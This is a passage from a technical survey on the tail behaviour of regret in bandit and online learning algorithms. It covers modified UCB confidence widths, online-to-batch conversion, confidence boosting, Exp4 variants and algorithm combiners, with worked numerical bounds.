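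*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends these results to much larger classes of rewards. It studies a generalisation of KL-UCB that attains the smallest possible expected regret for bounded rewards and for heavy-tailed rewards with a known bound on a moment. The paper's upper bound on the probability of playing the i-th best arm more than x times is about x^(−(i−1)). For the second-best arm, Markov's inequality already gives this exponent when x is a power of T, so the new bound is an improvement for smaller x and for worse arms. If the rewards can take only finitely many known values, the paper proves a sharper bound that matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly. For general bounded rewards, there is still a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

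### Wrong assumptions about the noise

Optimised algorithms are also sensitive to σ. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance σ² but the true variance is σ_0², the probability of regret above x with two arms is about x^(−σ²/σ_0²). If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this probability is about x^(−1/2). At a million rounds, the probability of linear regret is then of order 10^(−3) instead of 10^(−6), and the expected regret grows almost as fast as √T. Rewards that are correlated over time have a similar effect, even if their variance is as assumed.

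If UCB explores 1 + b times as much, the tail of its regret falls faster, like x^(−(1+b)). Fan and Glynn also prove that any algorithm whose probability of linear regret is at most about T^(−(1+b)) on every problem in a class must have an expected regret of at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins minimum. Regret of order ln T is therefore compatible with a probability of linear regret that falls like any fixed power of 1/T, but not with an exponentially small one.

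### A constant lead instead of a growing one

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, prove that the conflict extends beyond optimised algorithms. If a learner's expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on each fixed problem, its worst-case probability of linear regret cannot fall as fast as e^(−T^β) for any β > 0. This includes Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. They therefore give up logarithmic regret on fixed problems and require only expected regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, on the worst problem.

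Their change to the algorithm is small. The usual width is σ√(η·ln T/n), where η is a tuning parameter. They replace it with

σ√(η·T·ln T)/n

which is larger by a factor of √(T/n). The learner therefore explores much more at the start, but the width also shrinks faster.

The effect is easiest to see in successive elimination, a relative of UCB. The learner plays the remaining arms in turn and discards an arm when its average plus its width is below another arm's average minus its width. With two arms, this happens when one arm's total reward leads the other's by 2n times the width. Under the usual width, the required lead is 2σ√(η·n·ln T), which is small at the start, so a few bad rewards can eliminate the better arm. Under the new width, the required lead is always

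B = 2σ√(η·T·ln T)

On average, the better arm's lead grows by Δ each time the learner plays both arms, and the noise in each step has variance 2σ². The exponential argument used for Exp3-IX, with exponent Δ/σ², shows that the lead ever falls to −B with probability at most

e^(−ΔB/σ²) = exp( −2Δ√(η·T·ln T)/σ )

For a fixed gap, this is exponentially small in √T, but the comparison takes longer. The learner needs about B/Δ plays of the worse arm to reach the lead, so its regret is about B regardless of the gap, unless the gap is so small that the game ends first.

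In the earlier example with a million rounds, a gap of 0.1 and σ = 1, setting η = 0.01 gives B = 743. The typical regret rises from 276 to about 743, but the probability of discarding the better arm falls from the order of 10^(−7) to below 10^(−32).

The same calculation gives the tail for any x. Discarding the better arm can cause a regret of x only if Δ is at least x/T, so the probability of that regret is at most exp(−2x√(η·ln T/T)/σ). Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that the worst-case probability of a regret of order T^a is exp(−Ω(T^(a−1/2))) for every a between 1/2 and 1, where Ω hides a constant factor. Their proof also covers more than two arms, where one arm may eliminate the best arm and another cause the regret. Eliminating the best arm after n plays requires an error larger than the width, and keeping a bad arm requires an error larger than that arm's gap. The first error is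 unlikely when n is small, and the second when n is large. The probability of both is at most the square root of the product of their bounds, and n cancels in that product.

### Why the rate is the best possible

The lower bound adapts Fan and Glynn's argument and, like the previous section's linear bound, relies on the fact that a learner with low expected regret can explore only a little. Suppose the expected regret is at most E on every problem, and arm 1 is worse by Δ = x/T. The learner can then afford at most E/Δ plays of arm 1 on average. Raising arm 1's mean by 2Δ makes it the better arm, and the relative entropy between the two problems is at most

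(E/Δ)·(2Δ)²/(2σ²) = 2E·Δ/σ² = 2E·x/(σ²T)

In the second problem, the learner therefore has a probability of at least about exp(−2E·x/(σ²T)) of neglecting arm 1 and incurring a regret of about x. If E is of order √T, the exponent is of order x/√T, so the probability of linear regret cannot be far below e^(−√T). Simchi-Levi and colleagues' Theorem 3 states this in terms of exponents of T, so it ignores logarithmic factors.

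### K arms

With K arms, the new width gives expected regret of order K√T instead of √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Simchi-Levi and colleagues correct this by using

σ√(ln T/n)·max( √(η_1·T/(nK)), √η_2 )

For η_1 and η_2 of at least 4, the expected regret is at most 4K + 8σ√(max(η_1, η_2)·K·T·ln T). The probability of regret above x is at most about exp(−Ω(x/√(KT))). Turned into a high-probability bound, this says that for every δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

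σ√(KT)·ln(T/δ)/√(ln T)

One policy satisfies this bound for all δ. This answers, up to a logarithmic factor, a question from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook, which asked whether a single policy could achieve √(KT)·ln(1/δ) for every δ. Exp3-IX has a similar bound for all δ but needs bounded losses. Truncating the noise so that Exp3-IX applies would raise the dependence on δ to (ln(1/δ))^(3/2) and require the learner to know δ.

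A simple check connects the two forms. The maximum possible regret is of order T, so set

√(KT)·ln(1/δ) = T, which gives δ = e^(−√(T/K))

Setting x = T in the tail rate gives exp(−Ω(T/√(KT))) = exp(−Ω(√(T/K))), so the two rates agree. For 10 arms and a million rounds, √(T/K) is about 316 and exp(−√(T/K)) is about 10^(−137). The published theorem, with σ = 1 and both parameters equal to 4, gives a weaker bound of about 10^(−55) because its exponent has a smaller constant. At the same setting, the bound on expected regret is about 188,000, nearly a fifth of the maximum, so the constants are conservative for both the tail and the expectation.

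### Experiments

Simchi-Levi and colleagues simulated two arms with means 0.2 and 0.8 and normal noise of standard deviation 1. They ran each policy 5,000 times, with 500 rounds per run. Always playing the better arm earns 400 on average. The table shows the mean total reward for different values of κ = σ√η, which multiplies the width.

| Policy | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
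| UCB, usual width | 349.7 | 359.7 | 377.2 | 390.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 351.0 | 360.7 | 377.9 | 390.3 |
| UCB, new width without knowing T | 391.7 | 387.6 | 377.4 | 359.6 |

Comparing policies at the same κ is not informative, as they point out, because κ plays a different role in each. The policies have similar best means, but their reward distributions differ more. Under the usual width, a visible share of runs earned only about 100, the reward for always playing the worse arm, while the new widths produced almost no such runs.

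But the usual width is at a disadvantage here because the tested values of κ make δ large. It corresponds to δ = T^(−κ²/2), so κ = 0.1 gives δ = 0.97, which is close to always playing the arm with the best average, and even κ = 0.8 gives δ = 0.14. With δ = 1/T, failures would be far rarer, and 5,000 runs would show few of them. The new width can also do worse when it is too large. With four arms and κ = 0.8, UCB earned 310 on average with the new width and 369 with the usual one.

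### The trade-off between expectation and tail

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) covers the cases between logarithmic regret and regret of order √T. It assumes that expected regret is, up to logarithmic factors, of order T^α on the worst problem, with α at least 1/2, and of order T^β on each fixed problem, with β no larger than α. The lower bound follows the argument above: on a fixed problem, the logarithm of 1/P(linear regret) can be at most a constant times the expected regret on a neighbouring problem in which the arms' order is reversed. The probability of linear regret can therefore fall no faster than a power of 1/T when expected regret is of order ln T, and no faster than roughly e^(−T^β) when it is of order T^β.

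The policy that attains the best tail for every pair uses the smaller of two widths,

min( η_1·(T/K)^α·√(ln T)/n, η_2·√(T^β·ln T/n) )

For roughly the first T^(2α−β) plays of an arm, the second width is smaller. It is the usual UCB width with an extra factor of T^(β/2), so the learner still detects large gaps quickly. After that, the first width is smaller, which limits the regret on problems with small gaps.

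The best achievable tail also depends on whether the learner knows T. An entry of z in the table means that the probability of regret above x is about e^(−z) for large x, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | T known | T unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Worst problem | min(x/T^(1−α), T^β) | min(x/T^(1−α), x^β) |
| Fixed problem | T^β | x^β |

With α = β = 1/2, a million rounds and x = 10,000, the exponent on a fixed problem is 1,000 if the learner knows T but only 100 if it does not. On the worst problem it is 10 in both cases. The exponents on a fixed problem differ because a learner that doesn't know T must be ready for the game to end at any time. After a number of rounds proportional to x, its expected regret has to be of order x^β, so it has explored only that much, and the regret it has by then cannot shrink. For logarithmic regret, according to Simchi-Levi and colleagues, Salomon and Audibert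 showed in 2011 that a learner that doesn't know T cannot even guarantee that its regret concentrates around a mean of order ln T at a polynomial rate.

Successive elimination fails if T is unknown, because it may discard the best arm early, when the confidence width is still small, and never play it again. UCB keeps every arm available, so a width that grows with time eventually makes the learner try the best arm again.

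The design also works in some harder settings. In one, an opponent adds an unknown baseline to every arm's reward and can change it each round. Successive elimination then plays the remaining arms in a fresh random order on each pass, which removes the bias from comparisons between arms, and the tail bounds keep their form. It is an open question whether this is possible without knowing T. In linear bandits, the 2022 version has an exponent of order x/√(dT), up to a logarithm, but its expected regret has an extra factor of √d·ln T.

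### Choosing δ over time

A learner that does not know T usually lets δ shrink as the game goes on, for example as c/t in round t. Hira, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs*, examine the choice of c for arms whose rewards depend on a hidden state. If δ is too large, the learner mostly plays the arm with the best average so far and may stay with a bad one. If δ is too small, the widths dominate and the learner plays all arms about equally often. For two arms with gap Δ, their approximate bound on expected regret is

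C_1·Δ·c·ln T + C_2·(D²/Δ)·ln(T/c)

where C_1 and C_2 are constants and D measures how far the hidden state can distort the rewards. The best c is of order (D/Δ)²/ln T. In their test, (D/Δ)² was 400, so this is about 53 at the horizon of 2,000, which makes δ about 0.03 in the last round. Over 1,000 runs per setting, large values of c did give the lowest average regret.

This advice applies only to mean regret. In the UCB example above, the probability that the learner permanently stopped playing the best arm was roughly proportional to δ, so c = 53 would make this about 53 times as likely as c = 1. A smaller c may be better for a learner that runs only once.

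Hira and colleagues also consider a learner that does not know D. They multiply the width by a function f(t) that grows slowly without limit and so eventually exceeds D. The expected regret is then of order f(T)²·ln T, plus a constant for the rounds before f(t) exceeds D. They prove that learners that rarely switch arms cannot achieve expected regret of order ln T without knowing D.

Ordinary stochastic bandits have the same problem when σ is unknown. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) bounds both the expected regret and the tail of the regret for all rewards with exponentially light tails, without needing to know their scales. No learner can guarantee regret of order ln T over a class this large, but Ashutosh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a learner can come arbitrarily close.

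In reinforcement learning, Khodadadian and Moharrami's proof treats an initial stretch of episodes separately. The length of this stretch is a power of the total number of episodes, and the proof uses confidence bounds only for the regret after it.

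## From averaged regret to the choice of one policy

Users of an online learner often want one good policy to keep and care less about the losses along the way. If each round's data are drawn independently from the same distribution, low averaged regret means the learner's policies were good on average. Averaging them gives a single policy and adds a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/T) to its excess loss, but drawing one of them at random can multiply the excess loss by 1/δ.

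### Online-to-batch conversion

The risk of a policy f is its mean loss F(f) on a fresh sample. Its excess risk is F(f) − F(f*), where f* is the policy with the lowest risk in the class the learner competes with. Run an online learner on T independent samples and call the policy f_t that it uses in round t an iterate. Each iterate depends only on earlier samples, so its loss on the next sample is an unbiased estimate of its risk. As in Kakade and Tewari's analysis, the differences

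V_t = [ F(f_t) − F(f*) ] − [ ℓ_t(f_t) − ℓ_t(f*) ]

have mean zero given the past. Summing them and taking means gives

E[ (1/T)·Σ_t F(f_t) ] − F(f*) ≤ E[R_T]/T

Because f* is fixed, a bound on the pseudo-regret is enough here. For a bound that holds in a single run, note that V_t lies in an interval of length 2. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/T)·Σ_t F(f_t) − F(f*) ≤ R_T/T + √(2·ln(1/δ)/T)

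For Hedge with 10 policies, a million samples and δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is at most 0.0011 + 0.0037 = 0.0048. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) treats the learner's losses and those of f* separately and uses a looser form of the inequality. Its confidence term is therefore 2√(2·ln(2/δ)/T), which is 0.0078 here.

The conversion also works without a regret theorem. In *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile compare the average risk of the iterates with the loss the learner incurred. In its tight form, their inequality says that the average risk exceeds the average loss of the run by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2T)), which is 0.0019 in the example. The user can compute this limit on the risk from a finished run, and it is higher after an unlucky run because the learner's loss is higher.

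### Which iterate to keep

The bounds above concern the average risk of T policies, but the user must pick one. The simplest method is to draw a round τ uniformly at random and keep f_τ. Averaged over the draw, the risk of f_τ equals the average risk of the T policies, so its expected excess risk is at most E[R_T]/T.

In a single run, the random iterate can do much worse than the average. If the iterates belong to the class, no excess risk is negative, and Markov's inequality limits the excess risk of f_τ to 1/δ times the average with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose a learner spends the first 1,000 of a million rounds on a policy with excess risk 1 and the rest on f*. Its averaged regret is about 0.001, but the draw returns the bad policy with probability 0.001, so Markov's inequality holds with equality. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality doesn't help, because τ is drawn only once and no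 other draws can offset a bad one. For Hedge in the example above, splitting δ = 0.05 between the two sources of failure gives a limit of 0.15. At δ = 0.001, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

Averaging the iterates avoids the problem if the loss is convex. The risk of the average policy is then at most the average risk of the iterates, so both bounds above apply to it unchanged. A website that can't average its headlines can draw one of the iterates at random for each visitor. The mean loss of this randomised policy is the average risk, and the confidence term in the bound stays logarithmic. For Hedge, this amounts to drawing from the average of the probabilities p_t.

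Averaging at the end leaves the learner's own last point without a guarantee. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) computes each gradient at the running average of the learner's outputs instead of at the latest output. These running averages then converge themselves, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality again adds a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/T) times the diameter of the set and the largest gradient. According to *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025), the ordinary conversion is already enough to achieve the best possible rates on losses with bounded gradients, which are 1/√T for convex losses and 1/T for strongly convex ones.

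### Testing candidates on held-out data

The user can also set aside n fresh samples, measure the average loss of M candidate policies on them and keep the best. For one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error above x, in either direction, to 2e^(−2nx²). Giving each candidate a failure probability of δ/M shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all M estimates are within

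w = √( ln(2M/δ)/(2n) )

of the true risks. The chosen candidate's risk is at most w above its estimate, which is no higher than the estimate of the best candidate, which is at most w above that candidate's risk. The choice therefore costs at most 2w. In expectation it costs at most √(ln M/(2n)), because only the estimate of the chosen candidate suffers from the selection.

With 100,000 test samples and δ = 0.001, w is 0.0070 for 10 candidates and 0.0103 for a million. The user could therefore test every iterate of a long run, and the best of them is at least as good as their average. But with a million candidates, 2w is 0.021, more than four times the whole bound for the average iterate in the example. Testing makes most sense when the user cannot average or redraw the policies.

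The method of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues does not need a separate test set. Iterate f_t did not use the samples from round t onwards, so those samples can serve as its test data. The method chooses the iterate that minimizes the sum of its average loss on these samples and a penalty that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Late iterates have little test data and so a large penalty, but the penalties average to order √(ln(T/δ)/T) over the run. The chosen policy's risk is therefore at most the learner's average loss plus a term of this order, even if the loss is not convex.

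Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, sharpened the analysis. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives a bound by the same two authors in which, for an average loss of L, the added term is of order

ln(T²/δ)/T + √( L·ln(T²/δ)/T )

For a million samples and δ = 0.001, ignoring constants, this is about 0.0042 at L = 0.5, 0.0006 at L = 0.01 and 0.00003 at L = 0. It shrinks with L because, as with Freedman's inequality, losses between 0 and 1 that have a small mean also have a small variance.

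### Confidence boosting

If a learner's expected excess risk after n samples is at most ψ and nothing is known about its tail, Markov's inequality bounds the excess risk by ψ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.001, this bound is 1,000·ψ. Confidence boosting, which Schapire published in 1990, reduces the factor 1/δ to 2 but requires some additional data.

1. Run k = log₂(2/δ) copies of the learner, rounded up, each on its own n samples.
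2. Test the k resulting policies on n′ fresh samples and keep the best.

By Markov's inequality, each copy has an excess risk of 2ψ or more with probability at most 1/2. The copies are independent, so they all fail with probability at most 2^(−k) ≤ δ/2. Giving the test the other δ/2, the excess risk of the chosen policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2ψ + 2·√( ln(4k/δ)/(2n′) )

At δ = 0.001, this takes 11 copies. If the total amount of data is fixed, each copy gets less than an eleventh of it, so an excess risk that scales as 1/√n becomes more than 3 times as large.

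The test itself can become the bottleneck. Some learners have an expected excess risk of order 1/n, and a test with an error of order 1/√n′ would waste that advantage. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, avoids this for exp-concave losses. A loss is exp-concave with parameter λ if e^(−λ·loss) is a concave function of the policy's parameters. Squared error on a bounded range is an example. If X is the difference between the losses of a policy and of f* on one sample, and |X| ≤ B, then for a convex class

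E[X²] ≤ 4·(1/λ + B)·E[X]

So a policy with a small excess risk has losses close to those of f* on most samples, and the test can compare the two accurately. In d dimensions, with n samples, the boosted method has an excess risk of order d·ln(1/δ)/n. Mehta also shows that choosing the policy with the lowest average loss on the training data gives an excess risk of order (d·ln n + ln(1/δ))/n. Ignoring constants, with d = 10, a million samples and δ = 0.001, the numerators are 69 for the boosted method and 145 for the simpler one. With the same d and n, the boosted method's numerator becomes the larger one when δ falls below roughly 2·10^(−7), because it multiplies ln(1/δ) by d.

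Boosting improves the policy that the user keeps, but it cannot undo the losses that the copies have already incurred. The toy learner of the first section locks onto a bad action with probability 1/√T. Suppose we split a million live rounds among 11 copies of it, each tuned to its own share of about 91,000 rounds. All 11 copies lock onto the bad action with probability about 10^(−27), so the test almost certainly has a good policy to choose from. But at least one copy does so with probability 3.6%, and the regret is then at least about 91,000. With recorded data that reveal every loss, or in a simulator, the failed copies cause no real losses, and only the final policy counts.

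### A mixture with good expected risk and bad deviations

Every step that used Markov's inequality assumed that excess risk cannot be negative. This assumption fails for improper learners, which combine policies into one that lies outside the reference class. Improper learners are sometimes necessary. For a family of losses that includes squared error, Audibert's *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal* shows that, on some distributions, any learner that picks one of N given prediction rules has an expected excess risk of order √(ln N/T).

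The progressive mixture rule does better in expectation. After each sample it computes exponential weights for the N rules with learning rate λ, and it uses the weighted average of their predictions. The final predictor is the average of all these weighted averages, including the one before any data. If the loss is exp-concave in the prediction with parameter λ, the regret of the weighted average is at most ln N/λ for every T. The conversion then gives

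expected excess risk ≤ ln N/(λ·(T + 1))

Audibert's high-probability upper bound, however, has an extra term of order √(ln(1/δ)/T), and a matching lower bound shows that this term is necessary. For two suitable rules and every large enough T, there are a distribution and a δ for which the excess risk is at least of order √(ln(e/δ)/T) with probability at least δ.

In a numerical example of the lower-bound construction, the outcome is +1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise, and the loss is squared error. One rule always predicts +1, and the other always predicts −1 and has an excess risk of 0.04. With these losses λ = 1/8, and the weight on the better rule is 1/(1 + e^(−S/2)), where S is the number of +1 outcomes so far minus the number of −1 outcomes. Once there have been ten more −1 outcomes than +1 outcomes, this weight is below 0.007.

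Let u be the average of this weight over the run. The final prediction is 2u − 1, and its excess risk works out to

4·(1 − u)·(0.01 − u)

This is positive only if u is below 0.01, which requires −1 to lead for about 99% of the run. With 10,000 samples, −1 leads that long in roughly 1.4% of runs, and in about half of those the excess risk is above 0.03. The bound on the expected excess risk is 0.00055, more than 50 times smaller. In the other runs, the final prediction lies between +1 and −1 and beats both rules, by almost 1 if it is near zero. These runs more than offset the bad ones in the mean, much as lucky runs offset Exp3's linear losses.

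The faster rates from the earlier sections do not carry over, because their proofs bound the variance of a policy's loss difference by its excess risk. A prediction near zero has negative excess risk here, but its loss difference from the better rule has a variance of about 4.

Audibert's algorithm combines the rules differently and does achieve order ln(N/δ)/T with high probability. It first finds the rule ĝ with the lowest average loss on the training data. It then considers every weighted average of ĝ with one other rule and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on the same data. The progressive mixture, by contrast, can return any weighted average of all N rules.

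Online learners can be repaired too, as van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, show. They run the learner on a shifted loss, which evaluates each rule's prediction after moving it halfway towards the learner's own. If two predictions have losses a and b, exp-concavity with parameter λ implies that the loss at their midpoint is at most

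(a + b)/2 − (a − b)²/(4c), where c = 4·max(m, 1/λ)

and m limits the difference between the learner's loss and any rule's. The squared term pays for the variance in a Freedman-type inequality, as the curvature of the losses did in Ye's proof. If the regret on the shifted losses is at most R, the average predictor has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an excess risk of at most

( 2R + 2c·ln(1/δ) )/T

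Exponential weights on the shifted losses give R ≤ ln N/λ. In the example with two rules, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.045, compared with 0.157 for Audibert's upper bound on the ordinary rule. With a million samples, the two bounds are 0.00045 and 0.0156.

Confidence boosting is not a safe alternative for improper learners, because a small mean may again hide large positive values. *Logistic Regression* (2018) used a modified form of boosting to get a high-probability bound for such a learner, but van der Hoeven and colleagues report that this step is incorrect. Their own conversion gives a valid bound with the intended logarithmic dependence. Bounds obtained by this conversion can still be slightly loose. For logistic regression with exponential weights, *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) acknowledges that the ln T factor in its risk bound is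 known to be suboptimal.

### Choosing among N policies under bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, running Exp3-IX with each of N policies as an arm would give regret that grows like √(NT·ln N), even though policies that recommend the same action share the same loss. Exp4, by Auer and colleagues, uses this shared loss. It keeps a weight for every policy and plays each action with probability proportional to the total weight of the policies that recommend it. It then estimates each action's loss by importance weighting and assigns that estimate to every policy that recommended the action. Each observation thus helps evaluate all the policies that recommended the played action, and the pseudo-regret is of order √(KT·ln N).

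Exp4 uses the same kind of unstable estimates as Exp3, so its realised regret can be far larger than its expected regret. Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced Exp4.P in 2011. Much as Exp3.P does, it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of policies that recommend rarely played actions, and it keeps some forced exploration. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most 6√(KT·ln(N/δ)). Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested it on choosing news articles for visitors to Yahoo's front page, using a large set of recorded visits.

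Neu drops the forced exploration and uses implicit exploration, as in Exp3-IX. The resulting algorithm, Exp4-IX, satisfies for every δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ 2√(2KT·ln N) + ( √(2KT/ln N) + 1 )·ln(2/δ)

when η = 2γ = √(2·ln N/(KT)). If the learner can tune for one δ, the bound becomes about 2√(2KT·ln(N/δ)). The table gives the bounds for 10 actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.001.

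| Bound | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exp4-IX, every δ: main term | 23,500 | 33,200 |
| Exp4-IX, every δ: confidence term | 12,900 | 9,200 |
| Exp4-IX, tuned for δ | 33,200 | 40,700 |
| Exp4.P, tuned for δ | 70,500 | 86,400 |

Squaring the number of policies multiplies the main term by √2 and divides the confidence term by √2, because γ grows with √(ln N). Treating 1,000 policies as arms would instead give a main term of 235,000. Both algorithms store one weight per policy, which is infeasible when the policies are, say, all the settings of a large model.

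If the samples are independent, the conversion applies here too. The learner averages its weights over the run and, for each visitor, draws a policy from the averaged weights. With 1,000 policies and δ split equally, the excess risk is at most 0.038 + 0.004 = 0.042 with probability at least 0.999. The regret bound contributes 0.038 and the conversion 0.004, so nearly all of this bound is due to learning from bandit feedback.

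Held-out testing also becomes more expensive. Suppose the user collects n test rounds with actions drawn uniformly from the K available. A policy's estimated loss in a round is K times the observed loss if the policy agrees with the drawn action, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is at most K, so Freedman's inequality gives an error of at most about

√( 2K·ln(2M/δ)/n ) + 2K·ln(2M/δ)/(3n)

for all M policies at once. With 1,000 policies, 10 actions, 100,000 test rounds and δ = 0.001, this is 0.055, against 0.0085 if every loss were visible. Giving each policy its own 100 rounds would be far worse, with an error of 0.27.

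### Choosing among bandit algorithms

A user may also have several complete bandit algorithms and not know which one suits the problem. One may assume that rewards depend linearly on the context, while another ignores the context. Exp4 does not fit this case because its policies' recommendations do not depend on what the learner has played. A bandit algorithm improves only with the rewards of the rounds it plays, so its early results may not predict its later ones well.

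For stochastic rewards, *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* treats each algorithm as an arm in a UCB-style rule. Algorithm i comes with a claimed regret bound of C_i·t^(α_i) after t rounds of its own, with α_i between 1/2 and 1. If the claim holds, the algorithm's average reward after n_i rounds is at most about C_i·n_i^(α_i − 1) below the best possible mean. The combiner therefore runs the algorithm with the highest index

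average reward + min( 1, [ C_i·n_i^(α_i) + √(8·n_i·ln(T³N/δ)) ]/n_i ) − R_i/T

where N is now the number of algorithms and R_i is a target regret that the user sets for each. If an algorithm's rewards fall too far below its own earlier averages, its claim must be false and the combiner discards it.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some algorithm J satisfies its claim in every round, and that the targets are large enough. The combiner's regret is then at most 3R_J with probability at least 1 − 3δ. When every α_i is 1/2, the rounds given to another algorithm i cost at most about

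R_J·n_i/T + C_i²·T/R_i

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first terms add up to at most R_J over all the algorithms, and the user has to choose the targets so that the second terms do as well. If all the C_i equal C, a target of C·√(NT) is enough, so not knowing the right algorithm costs a factor of about √N.

Combining algorithms adds more regret when the C_i are unequal. Suppose there are 1,010 arms, with one UCB algorithm restricted to the first 10 and another to the remaining 1,000. UCB on all the arms has regret of about 32√T in the same rough units. The combiner can achieve about 15√T if the best arm is among the first 10, but about 1,030√T if it is not. With different targets, these figures become 24√T and 133√T. The user can therefore favour the algorithm that seems more likely to suit the problem, but regret is higher if that guess is wrong.

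A combiner can also make confidence boosting useful during a run. It takes about log₂(1/δ) copies of one algorithm, plus a few more so that the bound holds throughout, and limits how many rounds the bad copies receive. Those rounds still add regret, but a copy that gets stuck on a bad arm no longer adds regret for the rest of the game. The paper uses such a construction for algorithms with only expected-regret bounds, and the resulting bound is worse by logarithmic factors.

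The theorem's constants are very large, and little effort went into reducing them. One term in the target regret is 288·ln(T³N/δ)·√T at the equal settings above. For two algorithms, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, this term is about 14 million, or 14 times the maximum regret. The guarantee is vacuous until T reaches about four billion, so at ordinary horizons support for the method comes from its experiments.

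CORRAL, an earlier combiner, also works against adversarial losses, but only with base algorithms that meet a stability condition. A later version for stochastic rewards removes that condition but needs high-probability bounds for the base algorithms. It also needs memory proportional to TN, while the UCB combiner needs memory proportional to N. Regret balancing, another combiner, requires the exact regret bound of the best base algorithm. The UCB combiner can also achieve logarithmic regret when the other algorithms play only clearly worse policies, which the CORRAL approach seems unable to do.

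## When the confidence term exceeds the main term

With few actions or policies, the confidence term is larger than the main term at ordinary confidence levels. This holds for Hedge with fewer than 20 policies at 95% confidence, and for the published Exp3-IX bound with ten actions at 99% confidence. Playing for longer does not change this, because both terms fall at the same rate. The confidence term grows if the guarantee has to cover many learners at once or every round of a run.

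### The thresholds

Setting the two terms equal gives the δ below which the confidence term is the larger one. Hedge's terms are √(T·ln N/2) and √(T·ln(1/δ)/2), so its threshold is 1/N. For Exp3-IX tuned without δ, Neu's published terms are

2√(2KT·ln K) and √(2KT/ln K)·ln(2/δ)

apart from a single extra ln(2/δ), which is negligible in a long run. They are equal when ln(2/δ) = 2·ln K, or δ = 2/K². The proof supports a confidence term half as large, which moves the threshold to 2/K⁴. Exp4-IX has the same thresholds with N in place of K, because ln N replaces ln K in both terms.

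| Bound | Confidence term is larger when δ is below | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1/N | 0.1 for N = 10 |
| Exp3-IX, published | 2/K² | 0.02 for K = 10 |
| Exp3-IX, from the proof | 2/K⁴ | 0.0002 for K = 10 |
| Exp3.P, tuned without δ | K^(−5.15) | 0.000007 for K = 10 |
| Exp4-IX, published | 2/N² | 0.000002 for N = 1,000 |
| Exp4-IX, from the proof | 2/N⁴ | 2·10^(−12) for N = 1,000 |

T cancels in every row because quadrupling the number of rounds halves both terms of the averaged regret and does not change their ratio. The threshold is also the same when T is unknown. Neu's version for an unknown horizon multiplies both published terms by √2, so its threshold is still 2/K².

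Under bandit feedback, the threshold falls faster as the number of choices grows, because γ also grows and shrinks the confidence term relative to √(KT). This effect is stronger when the learner competes with sequences of actions. For ten actions, a million rounds and at most four switches, the published terms are equal only at δ ≈ 10^(−26). That threshold depends on T only through a logarithm.

By contrast, averaging Hedge's iterates into a single policy can make the confidence term exceed the main term. The average has an excess risk of at most √(ln N/(2T)) + √(2·ln(1/δ)/T), and the second term is larger whenever δ is below N^(−1/4). That threshold is 0.56 for 10 policies and 0.03 for a million, so at 99% confidence the conversion adds more to the bound than the learning does in both cases.

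### Ten actions and a million rounds

The next table gives the Exp3-IX bounds for K = 10 and T = 10^6. The main term of the untuned bound is about 13,570 in every row. The last column gives the total bound, 2√(2KT·ln(K/δ)), for a learner that tunes its parameters to that row's δ.

| δ | Confidence term, published | Confidence term, from the proof | Total when tuned for δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,880 | 5,440 | 20,590 |
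| 0.01 | 15,620 | 7,810 | 23,510 |
| 0.001 | 22,410 | 11,210 | 27,140 |
| 10^(−6) | 42,770 | 21,390 | 35,910 |

The published confidence term becomes larger than the main term as δ falls from 0.05 to 0.01. At δ = 10^(−6), it is three times the main term.

The tuned bound has ln K and ln(1/δ) under the same root, so it does not split into a main term and a confidence term. It is twice the untuned main term when ln(K/δ) = 4·ln K, or δ = 1/K³, which is 0.001 for K = 10. The published untuned bound already reaches twice its main term at δ = 0.02.

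Tuning for δ matters only for a learner who needs a very small δ. With the published constants, the untuned total is 19% larger than the tuned one at δ = 0.05 and 57% larger at δ = 10^(−6). Most of the gap at δ = 0.05 comes from slack in the published constant. If we take both totals from the proof, the untuned one is 7% larger at δ = 0.05 (19,010 against 17,740) and 39% larger at δ = 10^(−6) (34,970 against 25,140).

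### When the two terms shrink at different rates

The horizon does matter if the main term falls faster than 1/√T. Zhang and colleagues' bound for strongly convex losses with noisy gradients has a first term of order ln T and a noise term of order √T. The figures below use the settings from their experiment (d = 5, α = 1, D = 2, G = 3 and σ = 0.15) and a total failure probability of 0.05, split equally.

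| Rounds | First term | Noise term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87 | 26 |
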